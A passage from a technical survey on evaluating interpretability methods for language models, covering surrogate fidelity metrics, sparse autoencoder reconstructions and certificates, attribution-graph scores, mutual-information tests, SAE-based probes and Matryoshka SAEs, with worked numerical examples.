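D(M‖S) = sum over all tokens t of p_M(t) × log₂[p_M(t) / p_S(t)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's output distribution and the surrogate's is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is never negative, so errors on different inputs can't cancel. Suppose the original model gives Austin 50%, Dallas 40% and Houston 10%, while the surrogate gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If Austin is correct, both have a loss of 1 bit, but the divergence is 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.6 bits.

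Finally, one can compare the answers themselves. Agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model give the same top answer. For numerical predictions, researchers use R-squared, which has the same form as variance explained:

R² = 1 − [sum of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] / [sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here yᵢ is the model's prediction for input i, not the true value, ŷᵢ is the surrogate's prediction, and ȳ is the model's average prediction. Agreement and R² contain less detail than a divergence, but they are a harder test for a surrogate that stands alone, because no layers of the original model remain to compute part of the output.

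In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) report several of these measures for the same SAEs. They replaced the activations at one layer of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with a reconstruction from the 64 largest latent values. The original model's loss was 5.29 bits, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 16.97 bits. They smooth all the losses by mixing the model's probabilities half and half with uniform guessing. The loss recovered column below is calculated from their figures, with uniform guessing as the baseline.

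| Layer replaced | Loss (bits) | Loss recovered | Divergence (bits) | Same top token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15.72 | 11% | 12.05 | 1% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 41% | 7.70 | 15% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 71% | 3.87 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 78% | 2.96 | 47% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 78% | 3.06 | 50% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 92% | 1.11 | 67% |

At layer 30, the SAE recovers 92% of the loss, but the model's top prediction changes on a third of tokens. Which of two SAEs is better also depends on the measure. The layer 28 SAE has slightly better loss and agreement than the layer 24 SAE, but worse divergence.

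Early layers could give poor results because their reconstructions are worse or because a small error has more later layers in which to grow. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal separated these causes by feeding the true and the reconstructed activations through only a few further layers and comparing the results. Early reconstructions already did worse after these few layers, and their errors also grew faster. In GPT-2 Small the choice of layer mattered much less, so the pattern is not general. The rule of keeping 64 latents may also have hurt some of the SAEs, which were not necessarily trained with it.

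### What a score has to beat

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90% of the questions in a test. A surrogate that always answers "yes" agrees with it 90% of the time and explains nothing about how it tells the questions apart. A surrogate with 95% agreement therefore closes only half of the remaining gap:

(0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5

R² and variance explained have a built-in baseline, since always predicting the mean scores zero. That baseline is easy to beat, and the k-means clusters from the previous section explain 72% to 87% of the variance. An SAE that explains 80% may therefore have found nothing beyond a rough sorting of the data. A commenter who repeated the comparison on GPT-2 got about 87% with clusters and 95% with an SAE that had 32 active latents, so the SAE reduced the unexplained variance by about 62%. Inserting the cluster centres into the model would also be informative,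 because two reconstructions that explain equal variance can degrade the output by different amounts.

Comparisons between models must also account for the fact that loss falls more slowly as training compute grows. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 represents far more training compute than an increase from 4.5 to 5.0. To correct for this, some researchers estimate the compute needed to train a model from scratch to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. With OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. For many models, though, nobody has published the scaling curve that this estimate requires.

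The same divergence between a surrogate and its model could mean moderate damage to a weak model but the loss of most of a strong model's circuits. In a thought experiment where 95% of a model's circuits are destroyed, GPT-2's predictions would probably change a great deal, while a far stronger model might still get most common words right, since they are easy to predict. This is a reason not to apply one divergence threshold to models of different strength. It also suggests testing surrogates separately on difficult inputs, because an average over ordinary text consists mostly of easy predictions.

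### Completeness and replacement in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs need other scores, because the local replacement model already matches the original's output by construction. Neuronpedia's two scores measure how much of the influence in a graph passes through the features that someone has placed in supernodes. Completeness looks at each node in the simplified diagram and takes the share of its incoming edges that comes from grouped features. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

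completeness = [sum of I(t) × g(t)] / [sum of I(t)]

where I(t) is the influence of node t on the output and g(t) is the share of its input that comes from grouped features. Replacement instead follows influence all the way from the input tokens to the output.

Replacement is usually the lower of the two, because losses accumulate along a path. If grouped features supplied 83% of the input at every step, a path with three such steps would keep about 57% (0.83³) of its influence.

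For the two Dallas groupings described earlier, Birardi and Paulo report these values:

| Grouping | Features | Completeness | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| By hand | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The automatic selection includes 39% of the 1,182 features in the graph, while the human one includes less than 2%. A larger selection has an advantage on replacement, because each added feature can open new paths and closes none. (Completeness can fall, because an added feature is also a new node whose own inputs need explaining.) The human selection achieves 0.014 of replacement per feature, about twelve times as much as the automatic one. But this comparison favors smaller selections, because if the most influential features are picked first, later ones add less.

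To see how much of the difference is due to size, one could reduce the automatic selection to 21 features and compare it with the human selection, or compare its 458 features with the 458 most influential in the graph. Without such a comparison, the higher scores are not evidence that the automatic procedure selects better features. In entity-swap tests on the same graphs (covered in a later section), the two groupings of the Dallas features performed about equally well.

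Both scores depend on which features are in the diagram, not on how the researcher has grouped them into higher-level features. If someone moved half the "Texas" features into the "capital" supernode, completeness and replacement would stay exactly the same. The scores can therefore show that a diagram leaves out too much, but not that its groups are right. Neither score involves running a model on eight variables to see whether it still answers "Austin".

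### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

The Dallas comparison illustrates a general trade-off. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes it in terms of the surrogate's complexity, its fidelity to the model, and its coverage, meaning the range of inputs on which it has to match the model. A simple surrogate can closely match a complicated model over a small range of inputs. If the surrogate's complexity is fixed, wider coverage usually means lower fidelity.

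They demonstrated this with a neural network that sorts points in a plane into two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons. They chose one point, drew circles of various sizes around it, sampled 2,000 points within each circle and recorded how the network classified them. They fitted each sample with a logistic regression, which can only separate the classes with a straight line. These surrogates tended to become less accurate as the circles grew. The coefficient of one input variable also changed from negative in small circles to positive in the largest. Someone who used the surrogate from the largest circle to explain the network's decision near the chosen point would have got the direction of that variable's effect wrong.

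A second experiment, on medical data about diabetes, varied the number of variables the surrogate could use. Smaller regions tended to allow higher accuracy with fewer variables. These are toy problems, and distance in a plane has no obvious counterpart for text. Still, the trade-off between coverage, accuracy and number of variables affects any comparison between higher-level representations. The fifty-variable lookup table for state capitals had perfect fidelity because it covered only fifty prompts. A diagram for a single prompt covers even less, so its fidelity is weak evidence of how well the same groups would work on another prompt.

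### An essay scorer with 61 features

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, tested how summarising many measurements in a few variables affects fidelity. Their measurements come from the text, not from inside the network, but the step from many features to few is the same. They had about 13,000 student essays for each of three writing prompts, with human scores for Expression and for Conventions (grammar, punctuation and usage). They trained six versions of DeBERTa (a transformer that reads a whole text at once), one for each combination of prompt and trait. The networks' scores agreed with the human scores at about 0.78 to 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

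They then set the human scores aside and tried to predict the networks' scores from 61 features of each essay, such as sentence length, vocabulary, punctuation and word overlap between neighbouring sentences. Three of their four surrogates condensed these features into at most ten variables and fitted a linear regression to those variables. The fourth was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and can use all 61 features directly.

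| Surrogate | Variables | R² across the six networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composites chosen from theory | 6 | .33 to .57 |
| Clusters of correlated features | 3 to 10 | .26 to .55 |
| Statistical factors | up to 8 | .43 to .86 |
| Random forest | 61 | .81 to .95 |

The forest had the highest R² for every network, although Hemenway and Wolfe tested it on unseen essays and tested the linear surrogates on the same essays used to fit them. This difference hardly matters, because with ten variables and almost 13,000 essays, testing on the fitted data should raise R² by only about 0.001. The theory-based composites had sensible names like "Cohesion" and "Syntactic Complexity", but left 43% to 67% of the variance in the networks' scores unexplained.

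Hemenway and Wolfe can't tell whether the summaries failed because they discarded information or because a linear regression can't represent interactions and thresholds. A linear regression on all 61 features would help to separate these causes. The way the clusters were built may also have contributed. The procedure grouped features with strong positive or negative correlations and averaged them, so two features with a correlation of −1 would cancel out completely. The clusters' low scores are therefore evidence against this way of averaging, but not necessarily against small representations in general. The best result for the factors, .86 with at most eight variables, suggests that a small summary can sometimes do well.

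The forest has higher fidelity but is too complex for anyone to read as an explanation. Its 100 trees have up to ten levels each, which allows about 100,000 end points in total. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore summarised it with SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features. For all six networks, the most important feature was "cohesion strength", a combination of word overlap between neighbouring sentences and the number of sentences.

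Surprisingly, for the networks that score Conventions, only 12% to 18% of the importance among the top features belonged to features that Hemenway and Wolfe had linked to the scoring rubric for that trait, compared with 90% to 95% for Expression. The networks may respond to cohesion and length when they are supposed to score grammar. Alternatively, the grammar features may have been too crude, or the list linking features to the rubric may have been incomplete. A surrogate can reach a high R² in all these cases, because students who write longer and more coherent essays tend to make fewer mistakes. Distinguishing between these explanations would require changing one property of an essay while keeping the others fixed.

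### Matching a network without its advantage

High fidelity can also leave out the part of a network that makes it worth explaining. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. He compared both with an ordinary linear model that he had fitted directly to the real costs. The R² values were:

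- surrogate against the network's predictions: 0.92
- network against the real costs: 0.87
- ordinary linear model against the real costs: 0.78
- surrogate against the real costs: 0.67

The surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's predictions, but it predicts the real costs worse than the ordinary linear model does. Some shortfall is expected, because the surrogate was fitted to the network's estimates and so learned some of their errors. More importantly, the network's advantage over a linear model must lie in the nonlinear part of its behaviour, which a linear surrogate leaves out. The surrogate therefore can't explain why the network beats simpler models, even though it reproduces the network's predictions closely.

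Eshbaugh found a related problem with Californian house prices. He trained the network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested it on that group and on the richest and poorest tenths. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the richest districts. Its typical error was 0.20 larger than the network's in the middle group but 0.09 smaller in the richest. The surrogate is therefore the better choice for estimating prices in the richest districts, but avoiding the network's mistakes doesn't make it a better explanation of the network, because those mistakes are part of the behaviour to be explained.

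These networks are tiny, and Eshbaugh looked only at linear surrogates. But the lesson also applies to language models, because simple statistics, such as which word most often follows another, predict many tokens. A surrogate could match a large model on most tokens by reproducing these statistics, yet miss the abilities that distinguish the large model from a small one. One check is to measure how often a much simpler model agrees with the large one, and to use that rate as the baseline in the calculation above for 95% agreement. Even a surrogate that passes this check may compute its outputs differently from the model. Tests on systems with known explanations, described in a later section, show that output agreement can't validate an explanation.

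### A certificate for SAE reconstructions

All these scores come from a finite sample of inputs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derive a certificate that extends such measurements to all text of the same kind. They first run the model on a set of calibration texts and collect every latent that is among the 64 strongest on any of them. This gives a pool of latents. On a separate set of texts they then measure three quantities:

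- the loss of the model when it runs on SAE reconstructions that use only latents from the pool
- the gap, which is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted SAE inserted
- the mismatch, which is the share of texts that need a latent from outside the pool

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the original model's expected loss then satisfies

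L(M) ≤ proxy loss + gap + Δ × mismatch + sampling margin

Here "proxy loss" is the first quantity in the list and Δ is the width of the range in which the smoothed loss can lie, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The sampling margin shrinks as the number N of test texts grows, and equals

2Δ × √[ln(3/δ) / 2N] + Δ × √[ln(6/δ) / 2N]

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B with 10,000 texts, the proxy loss is 6.206 bits and the gap is 0.915 bits. The mismatch of 0.29% adds 0.049 bits, and the margin adds 0.748 bits if δ is 0.05. The total is about 7.92 bits, below the 16.97 bits of uniform guessing, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the certificate as informative. They also obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B.

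The size of the calibration set can matter a great deal. For Llama-3-8B, reducing it from 2.24 million to 0.28 million tokens raised the mismatch from 0.3% to 25% and the bound from 7.92 to 12.05 bits, though the SAE had not changed.

The certificate guarantees only a bound on the original model's average loss, which can be bounded much more tightly without any SAE, at about 5.50 bits for the same 10,000 texts. Using the SAE adds a pass-or-fail test of the reconstruction, but the test is easy to pass. The proxy loss is roughly the original loss plus the gap, and the formula adds the gap again, so with plenty of text and hardly any mismatch the bound is about L(M) + 2 × gap. The bound for Llama-3-8B would therefore stay below 16.97 bits as long as the gap is under (16.97 − 5.29) / 2 = 5.84 bits. A gap of that size divides the typical smoothed probability of the correct token by more than fifty.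 Given enough text, the SAE at layer 24 passes even though it changes the model's top prediction on more than half of tokens.

A failure is more informative than a pass. The SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 would fail even with unlimited test data, so explanations of Llama-3-8B that depend on these reconstructions start from a badly degraded model. A pass applies only to English web pages like those in the test, and it doesn't show whether single latents are meaningful or have the effects their labels suggest, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out.

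### Open models as surrogates for closed ones

The term "surrogate fidelity" can also mean how well one model stands in for another. Outside researchers can't see the internals of closed models, so they often study an open model and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of fidelity across eleven models from four families: the open Llama and Qwen, and the closed GPT and Gemini.

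Their main test was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they computed each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds, which is 1 if one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's. They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the two models' changes, and it measures whether the models depend on the same sentences.

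Across all pairs of models, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity dropped to 0.168. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven settings, which included other benchmarks. Models thus tend to agree more on answers than on the evidence for them. Random variation in the responses can't explain this, because the ceiling for attribution fidelity was at least 0.91 in repeated measurements on BoolQ.

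There is an important exception. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "yes", the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. For questions with the answer "no", they were 0.407 and 0.429. When they also required that both models had answered correctly, the order reversed:

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
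| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer "yes", both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer "no", both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

This is because the log-odds of two competent models form two clusters, one for each answer. If the models agree on which questions belong in which cluster, their log-odds correlate highly even when their confidence varies independently within each cluster. This agreement doesn't raise the correlation between attributions, because subtracting one log-odds value from another removes the difference between the clusters. The reversed order therefore shows that much of the original 0.718 came from agreement on "yes" or "no". It doesn't establish that models share reasons more than answers, because selecting questions that both models got right also narrows the range of the log-odds, which by itself can lower a correlation.

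Internal similarity was also a poor guide. The open models distributed their attention over the prompt in very similar ways (median squared correlation 0.90), but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about which sentences mattered to another (median 0.002).

An open model can still help answer some questions about a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. Qwen was right 82% of the time on the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported its own answer. Picking a sentence at random would be right 29% of the time, and a simple rule based on shared words 63%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. The test requires the closed model's token probabilities, so it can't be run on the Claude and GPT-5 families.

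## Prediction tests: how much each higher-level feature tells about the output

Surrogate fidelity gives one score to a whole set of variables. If a diagram with five variables reproduces the model's answers well, the score doesn't show whether all five contribute or two would have been enough. To find out, researchers can measure how much each variable helps predict the output.

### Mutual information

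The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output Y in bits. The mutual information between a variable X and the output is the amount by which knowing X reduces this uncertainty on average:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. For a representation with n variables, one can divide their joint information by their number:

information per feature = I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y) / n

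The lookup table for the fifty state capitals supplies all log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits, or 0.113 bits per feature. Six yes-or-no variables could supply the same information, at 0.94 bits per feature, if each gave one binary digit of the state's position in an alphabetical list, but "the third digit is 1" isn't a helpful label. A single variable that holds the model's entire internal state scores highest, at 5.64 bits, so high information per feature is useful only if people can also understand the features.

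The lookup table also shows that individual scores don't add up to the joint score. Its variables carry overlapping information, so their fifty scores of 0.141 bits sum to 7.07 bits, more than the 5.64 bits there are to know about the output.

### Duplicates and combinations

Adding individual scores can overstate or understate how much information a set of variables gives about the output. Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, each half the time, so the output has an entropy of 1 bit. If two variables both always match the output, each carries 1 bit about it, but together they still carry only 1 bit because they are redundant.

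In the opposite case, one variable records whether the review contains "good" or "bad", and the other whether it contains "not". The model answers "positive" for "good" and "not bad", and "negative" for "bad" and "not good", which is an exclusive-or of the two variables. If all four phrases are equally common, neither variable alone helps predict the output, but the two together determine it, which is called synergy.

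| Information about the output (bits) | Duplicates | Exclusive-or |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First variable alone | 1 | 0 |
| Second variable alone | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 0 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 |
| Information per feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second variable once the first is known | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the conditional information, which measures what a variable adds to the variables already known:

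I(X₂; Y | X₁) = H(Y | X₁) − H(Y | X₁, X₂)

Unlike the individual scores, these contributions do add up:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y | X₁)

The sum is 1 bit in both cases, 1 + 0 for the duplicates and 0 + 1 for the exclusive-or. Conditional information also shows which variables to merge. Merging the two duplicates loses no information about the output and raises the information per feature from 0.5 to 1 bit.

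However, the credit each variable gets depends on the order in which the variables are added. Each duplicate adds nothing once the other is known, so a researcher who tested each one given the other might discard both and lose the whole bit. SHAP values average over all possible orders, which gives every variable in both examples 0.5 bits. These credits add up to the correct total, but they can't be used to distinguish redundancy from synergy.

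### Estimating information from limited data

Counting how often each combination of values occurs with each output gives an estimate of mutual information, but the estimate quickly becomes unreliable as the number of variables grows. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations. If someone recorded twenty random coin tosses for each of 10,000 texts, more than 99% of the texts would have a combination that no other text had. Based on the counts, the tosses would then appear to determine the model's output almost perfectly.

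Researchers avoid this by training a predictor on one part of the data and measuring its loss, in bits, on the rest. On average the loss can't be lower than H(Y | X), so H(Y) minus the loss tends to underestimate the information. They can estimate conditional information by training a second predictor without the variable being tested and comparing the two losses.

A low estimate can mean that the variable is uninformative, that the predictor is too simple or that there was too little training data. In the film reviews, a logistic regression on "good" and "not" gives an estimate of zero, because it can't represent an exclusive-or without the product of the two variables as an extra input. With many variables and few examples, a predictor can fit so much noise that the estimated information on new data is negative.

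Selecting variables beforehand leaves fewer coefficients to estimate, but the selection can also miss useful variables. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that ranks SAE latents by the mutual information between their firing and a class label, then fits a logistic regression to the top 1, 20 or 100. A ranking that scores each latent separately can fill up with near-duplicates, and it would put "not" at the bottom in the film-review example.

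### Groups that predict more than their best member

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) tested whether groups of latents carry joint information about a model's output. It looked for groups that represent a belief, meaning a probability distribution over a few hidden states of the text. With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle, where the corners represent certainty about one state and the interior represents mixtures. Three weights that add up to 1, called barycentric coordinates, give the point's position.

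Earlier research had found such shapes in small transformers trained on sequences from processes with known hidden states. Levinson first tried his method on a small transformer trained on five such processes at once. With the best settings, it found a separate cluster for each process, and these clusters predicted the true beliefs with an average R² of 0.61. He then applied the method to Gemma-2-9B in three steps:

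1. He clustered the 16,384 latents of an SAE on layer 20 by their decoder directions, putting latents together if their directions lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. He did this twice, once with 512 clusters and once with 768.
2. For each candidate cluster, he computed the part of the SAE's reconstruction that came from its latents, on tokens where at least one of them was active.
3. He trained a small network to describe these vectors as mixtures of two to seven corner points, and looked for clusters where the error stopped falling sharply at some number of corners.

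This left 13 priority clusters with 4 to 26 latents each. Eleven had three corners and two had four. As a control, Levinson randomly divided the latents into groups with the same size distribution. Only three of these random groups passed the same screening.

A cluster can look like a triangle without representing mixtures, because each latent may just cover its own region. Levinson calls this tiling, and expects that when it happens, the best single latent will predict the output as well as the coordinates do. To test this, he fit linear models to predict the log-probability Gemma gave to each of the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most. For each token, he compared the R² of the coordinates with that of the best single latent on held-out data. He did this separately for samples near the corners and samples from the interior.

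Five of the 13 priority clusters passed at least one version of the test, and none of the null clusters did. (One caption in the paper states that a null cluster passed on interior samples, but the reported results show otherwise.) The five were:

| Cluster | Latents | Tokens where the coordinates won, near corners | Tokens where the coordinates won, interior | Steering score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
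| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |

The gains in R² were moderate. Near the corners, the coordinates of cluster 512_181 reached an R² of 0.612 on average, and its best latent reached 0.539. If all the quantities were normally distributed, an R² would correspond to −½ × log₂(1 − R²) bits, so this would be a gain from 0.56 to 0.68 bits of information about a token's log-probability.

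Levinson regards it as his central result that five of the 13 real clusters passed and none of the three null clusters did. Three null clusters are too few for this to be more than weak evidence. If null clusters passed as often as real ones, all three would still fail with a probability of (8/13)³, or 23%. The null clusters were also mostly larger than the real ones, with 17, 47 and 51 latents. The p-values below 10⁻¹⁴ for some clusters are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 50 tokens in a test come from the same text samples and are not independent.

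Tiling could also give the coordinates an advantage over a single latent near the corners. In cluster 768_596, one latent supplies at least 97% of the cluster's activity at each corner, so the coordinates there mostly record which of three latents is active. If the corners are equally common, this gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits about the position. A single latent can only distinguish its own corner from the other two, which gives 0.92 bits. The coordinates could therefore predict better even if the model never represented a mixture. Samples from the interior are a better test, and there this cluster's coordinates did worse than the best latent, with an R² of −0.003 against 0.093.

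Even the interior test has a baseline that is easy to beat. It compares a position in a triangle, which takes two numbers, with a single latent, which supplies one, and a second informative number usually improves prediction. Comparing the coordinates with the best pair of latents, or with all of the cluster's latents together, would show whether the triangle summarises the cluster well. Levinson raises the possibility that the 26 latents of cluster 512_181 combine several overlapping distinctions.

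The steering evidence is even weaker. Levinson had one language model label the corners, then tested whether a second model could use each label to recognise text from that corner. Eight priority clusters passed, but only one of them was among the five that had passed the prediction test. He then pushed Gemma's activations towards a chosen corner and had the second model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's label. The best scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419 for the eight real clusters and from 0.150 to 0.358 for the null clusters.

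Cluster 768_596 had the highest score. Its labels were third-person, first-person and second-person language, though the judging model could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unsteered text. It is the only cluster with some support from both tests. The evidence for the other four shows that their coordinates predict Gemma's output, but not that changing those coordinates changes the output.

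### What probes find in SAE latents

A larger body of evidence comes from probes, classifiers that predict a label, such as "harmful", from a model's activations. Researchers often score them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information about a label that the activations lack. A probe on latents can only do better than a probe on activations if the latents make the information easier to use. Many researchers expected them to, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training data.

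In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this expectation on harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get around the model's refusals). They tested the probes on prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and harmless requests that only looked harmful, such as asking for a dangerous text in capital letters.

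An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about twenty latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction. A linear probe trained on reconstructed activations scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar kinds of prompts, but 0.048 lower on new ones. Smith and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for the loss: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or its latents may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. Their comparison also somewhat understates the value of SAEs. The researchers had used the latents to discover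 that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed this and similar clues before training either kind of probe.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 classification datasets. A simulated practitioner chose the best method on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score and brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In a direct comparison, SAE probes had no overall advantage when some of the training labels were wrong. One latent that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded mainly to the English words.

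In contrast, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that SAE features often did better than the model's activations on tasks such as detecting toxic text and jailbreaks. But they added up each latent's activity over all tokens, while their probe on the activations used only the last token. They also gave the classifier the full set of latents, so their result provides little evidence on whether a small number of variables is enough.

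Kantamneni and colleagues found that comparisons between SAE probes and baselines can depend on how much of the text each probe uses. SAE probes that saw only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's maximum over the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines also included a probe that learned which tokens to attend to.

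The same problem may explain an earlier result from Anthropic. *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* compared feature classifiers with activation classifiers for detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons, and found a slight advantage for the features. The researchers took the maximum value of each feature over the text, and did the same for each entry of the activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that single entries are unlikely to be meaningful on their own, so their maximums make a poor baseline. The Anthropic team asked readers to treat the findings as preliminary.

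Pooling over tokens can't account for all the disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both examined pooling, and that their studies also differed in data, classifiers and how they selected latents. Separating the causes would require an experiment that varied one of these at a time.

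Two more studies compared single features with simple alternatives. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), the best single coordinate of the original representation detected labels better than the best single SAE feature in all 18 settings, with an AUROC advantage of 0.0002 to 0.18. The comparison isn't exact because the two methods searched different numbers of candidates. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted the error in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, although no single latent passed the validation tests for that property. As with the film reviews, a group of variables can contain information that can't be read from any one of them.

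### Labels, outputs and unused information

The labels in these studies describe the text, not the model's output. Smith and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful even if a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing it. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, and the model refuses half of the harmful prompts and no others. A variable that tracks harmful intent perfectly then carries 1 bit of information about the label, but only H(0.25) − 0.5 × H(0.5) = 0.31 bits about whether the model refuses.

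A variable can also predict a label for reasons that have nothing to do with the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. Labels can also be wrong. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote more often than the linear probe did, so a good score on the original labels would partly have reflected agreement with their mistakes.

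Information measures can also serve other purposes. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, use mutual information to find the set of words that best describes a latent. A high value means that the words fit the latent, but it doesn't show how well the latent predicts the output.

Predicting the model's own output, as Levinson did, avoids the problems with labels. But a variable may predict the output without helping to produce it, because activations also preserve patterns in the input that later layers don't use.

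Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example with three activations. Input A produces the values (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0). The later layers add the second and third values and ignore the first, so the output is 1 for A and 0 for B. If both inputs are equally common, the first and third values each carry 1 bit of information about the output, and neither adds anything once the other is known. No amount of data on these inputs would show which one the model uses, but changing the values does. Setting the first value to zero on input A leaves the output at 1, while setting the third to zero changes it to 0.

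## Training experiments: dictionaries with several levels, and whether their features recur

A prediction test can only compare variables that a dictionary contains. Ordinary SAE training often drops the general variables that a higher-level representation most needs, such as "punctuation", or captures them only partly. Several teams have changed the training to keep them. Researchers can also judge a dictionary by retraining it with a different random seed, dataset or dictionary size and checking whether the same features recur.

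### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting can leave a larger dictionary with separate latents for question marks, full stops and commas, but none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing wherever a more specific latent fires. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. Anyone who looked only at the general latent would conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

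A small example shows why a sparsity penalty favours absorption. Let p be the direction for "female word" and c the direction for whatever is special about "Lily". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The activation vector is p on "girl" and p + c on "Lily", since Lily is always a female word too. Two dictionaries reconstruct both vectors perfectly:

| Dictionary | Directions of its two latents | Values on "girl" | Values on "Lily" | Sum on "Lily" |
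| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | p and c | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | p and (p + c)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and √2 | 1.41 |

The penalty is α times the sum of the values, so absorption lowers it by 0.59α on every "Lily" and doesn't change it on "girl". The absorbed dictionary therefore has the lower loss for any α above zero. A simple encoder can compute the absorbed values. The dot product of the activation vector with p − c is 1 on "girl" and 0 on "Lily", and the dot product with √2c is 0 on "girl" and √2 on "Lily". SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents have the same problem, because absorption frees a latent for another use. Description length can guard against absorption, as the "animal" and "bird" calculation showed, but only with a code that uses the hierarchy.

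### Matryoshka SAEs: nested reconstructions

A Matryoshka SAE penalizes absorption because its first block of latents must also reconstruct the input on its own. Suppose that block contains only the "female word" latent, with direction p. If the latent fires on "Lily", the block's squared error is 1, the part that c would have supplied. If absorption keeps it off, the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss and still removes only 0.59α, so it lowers the total loss only if α is above 1.7.

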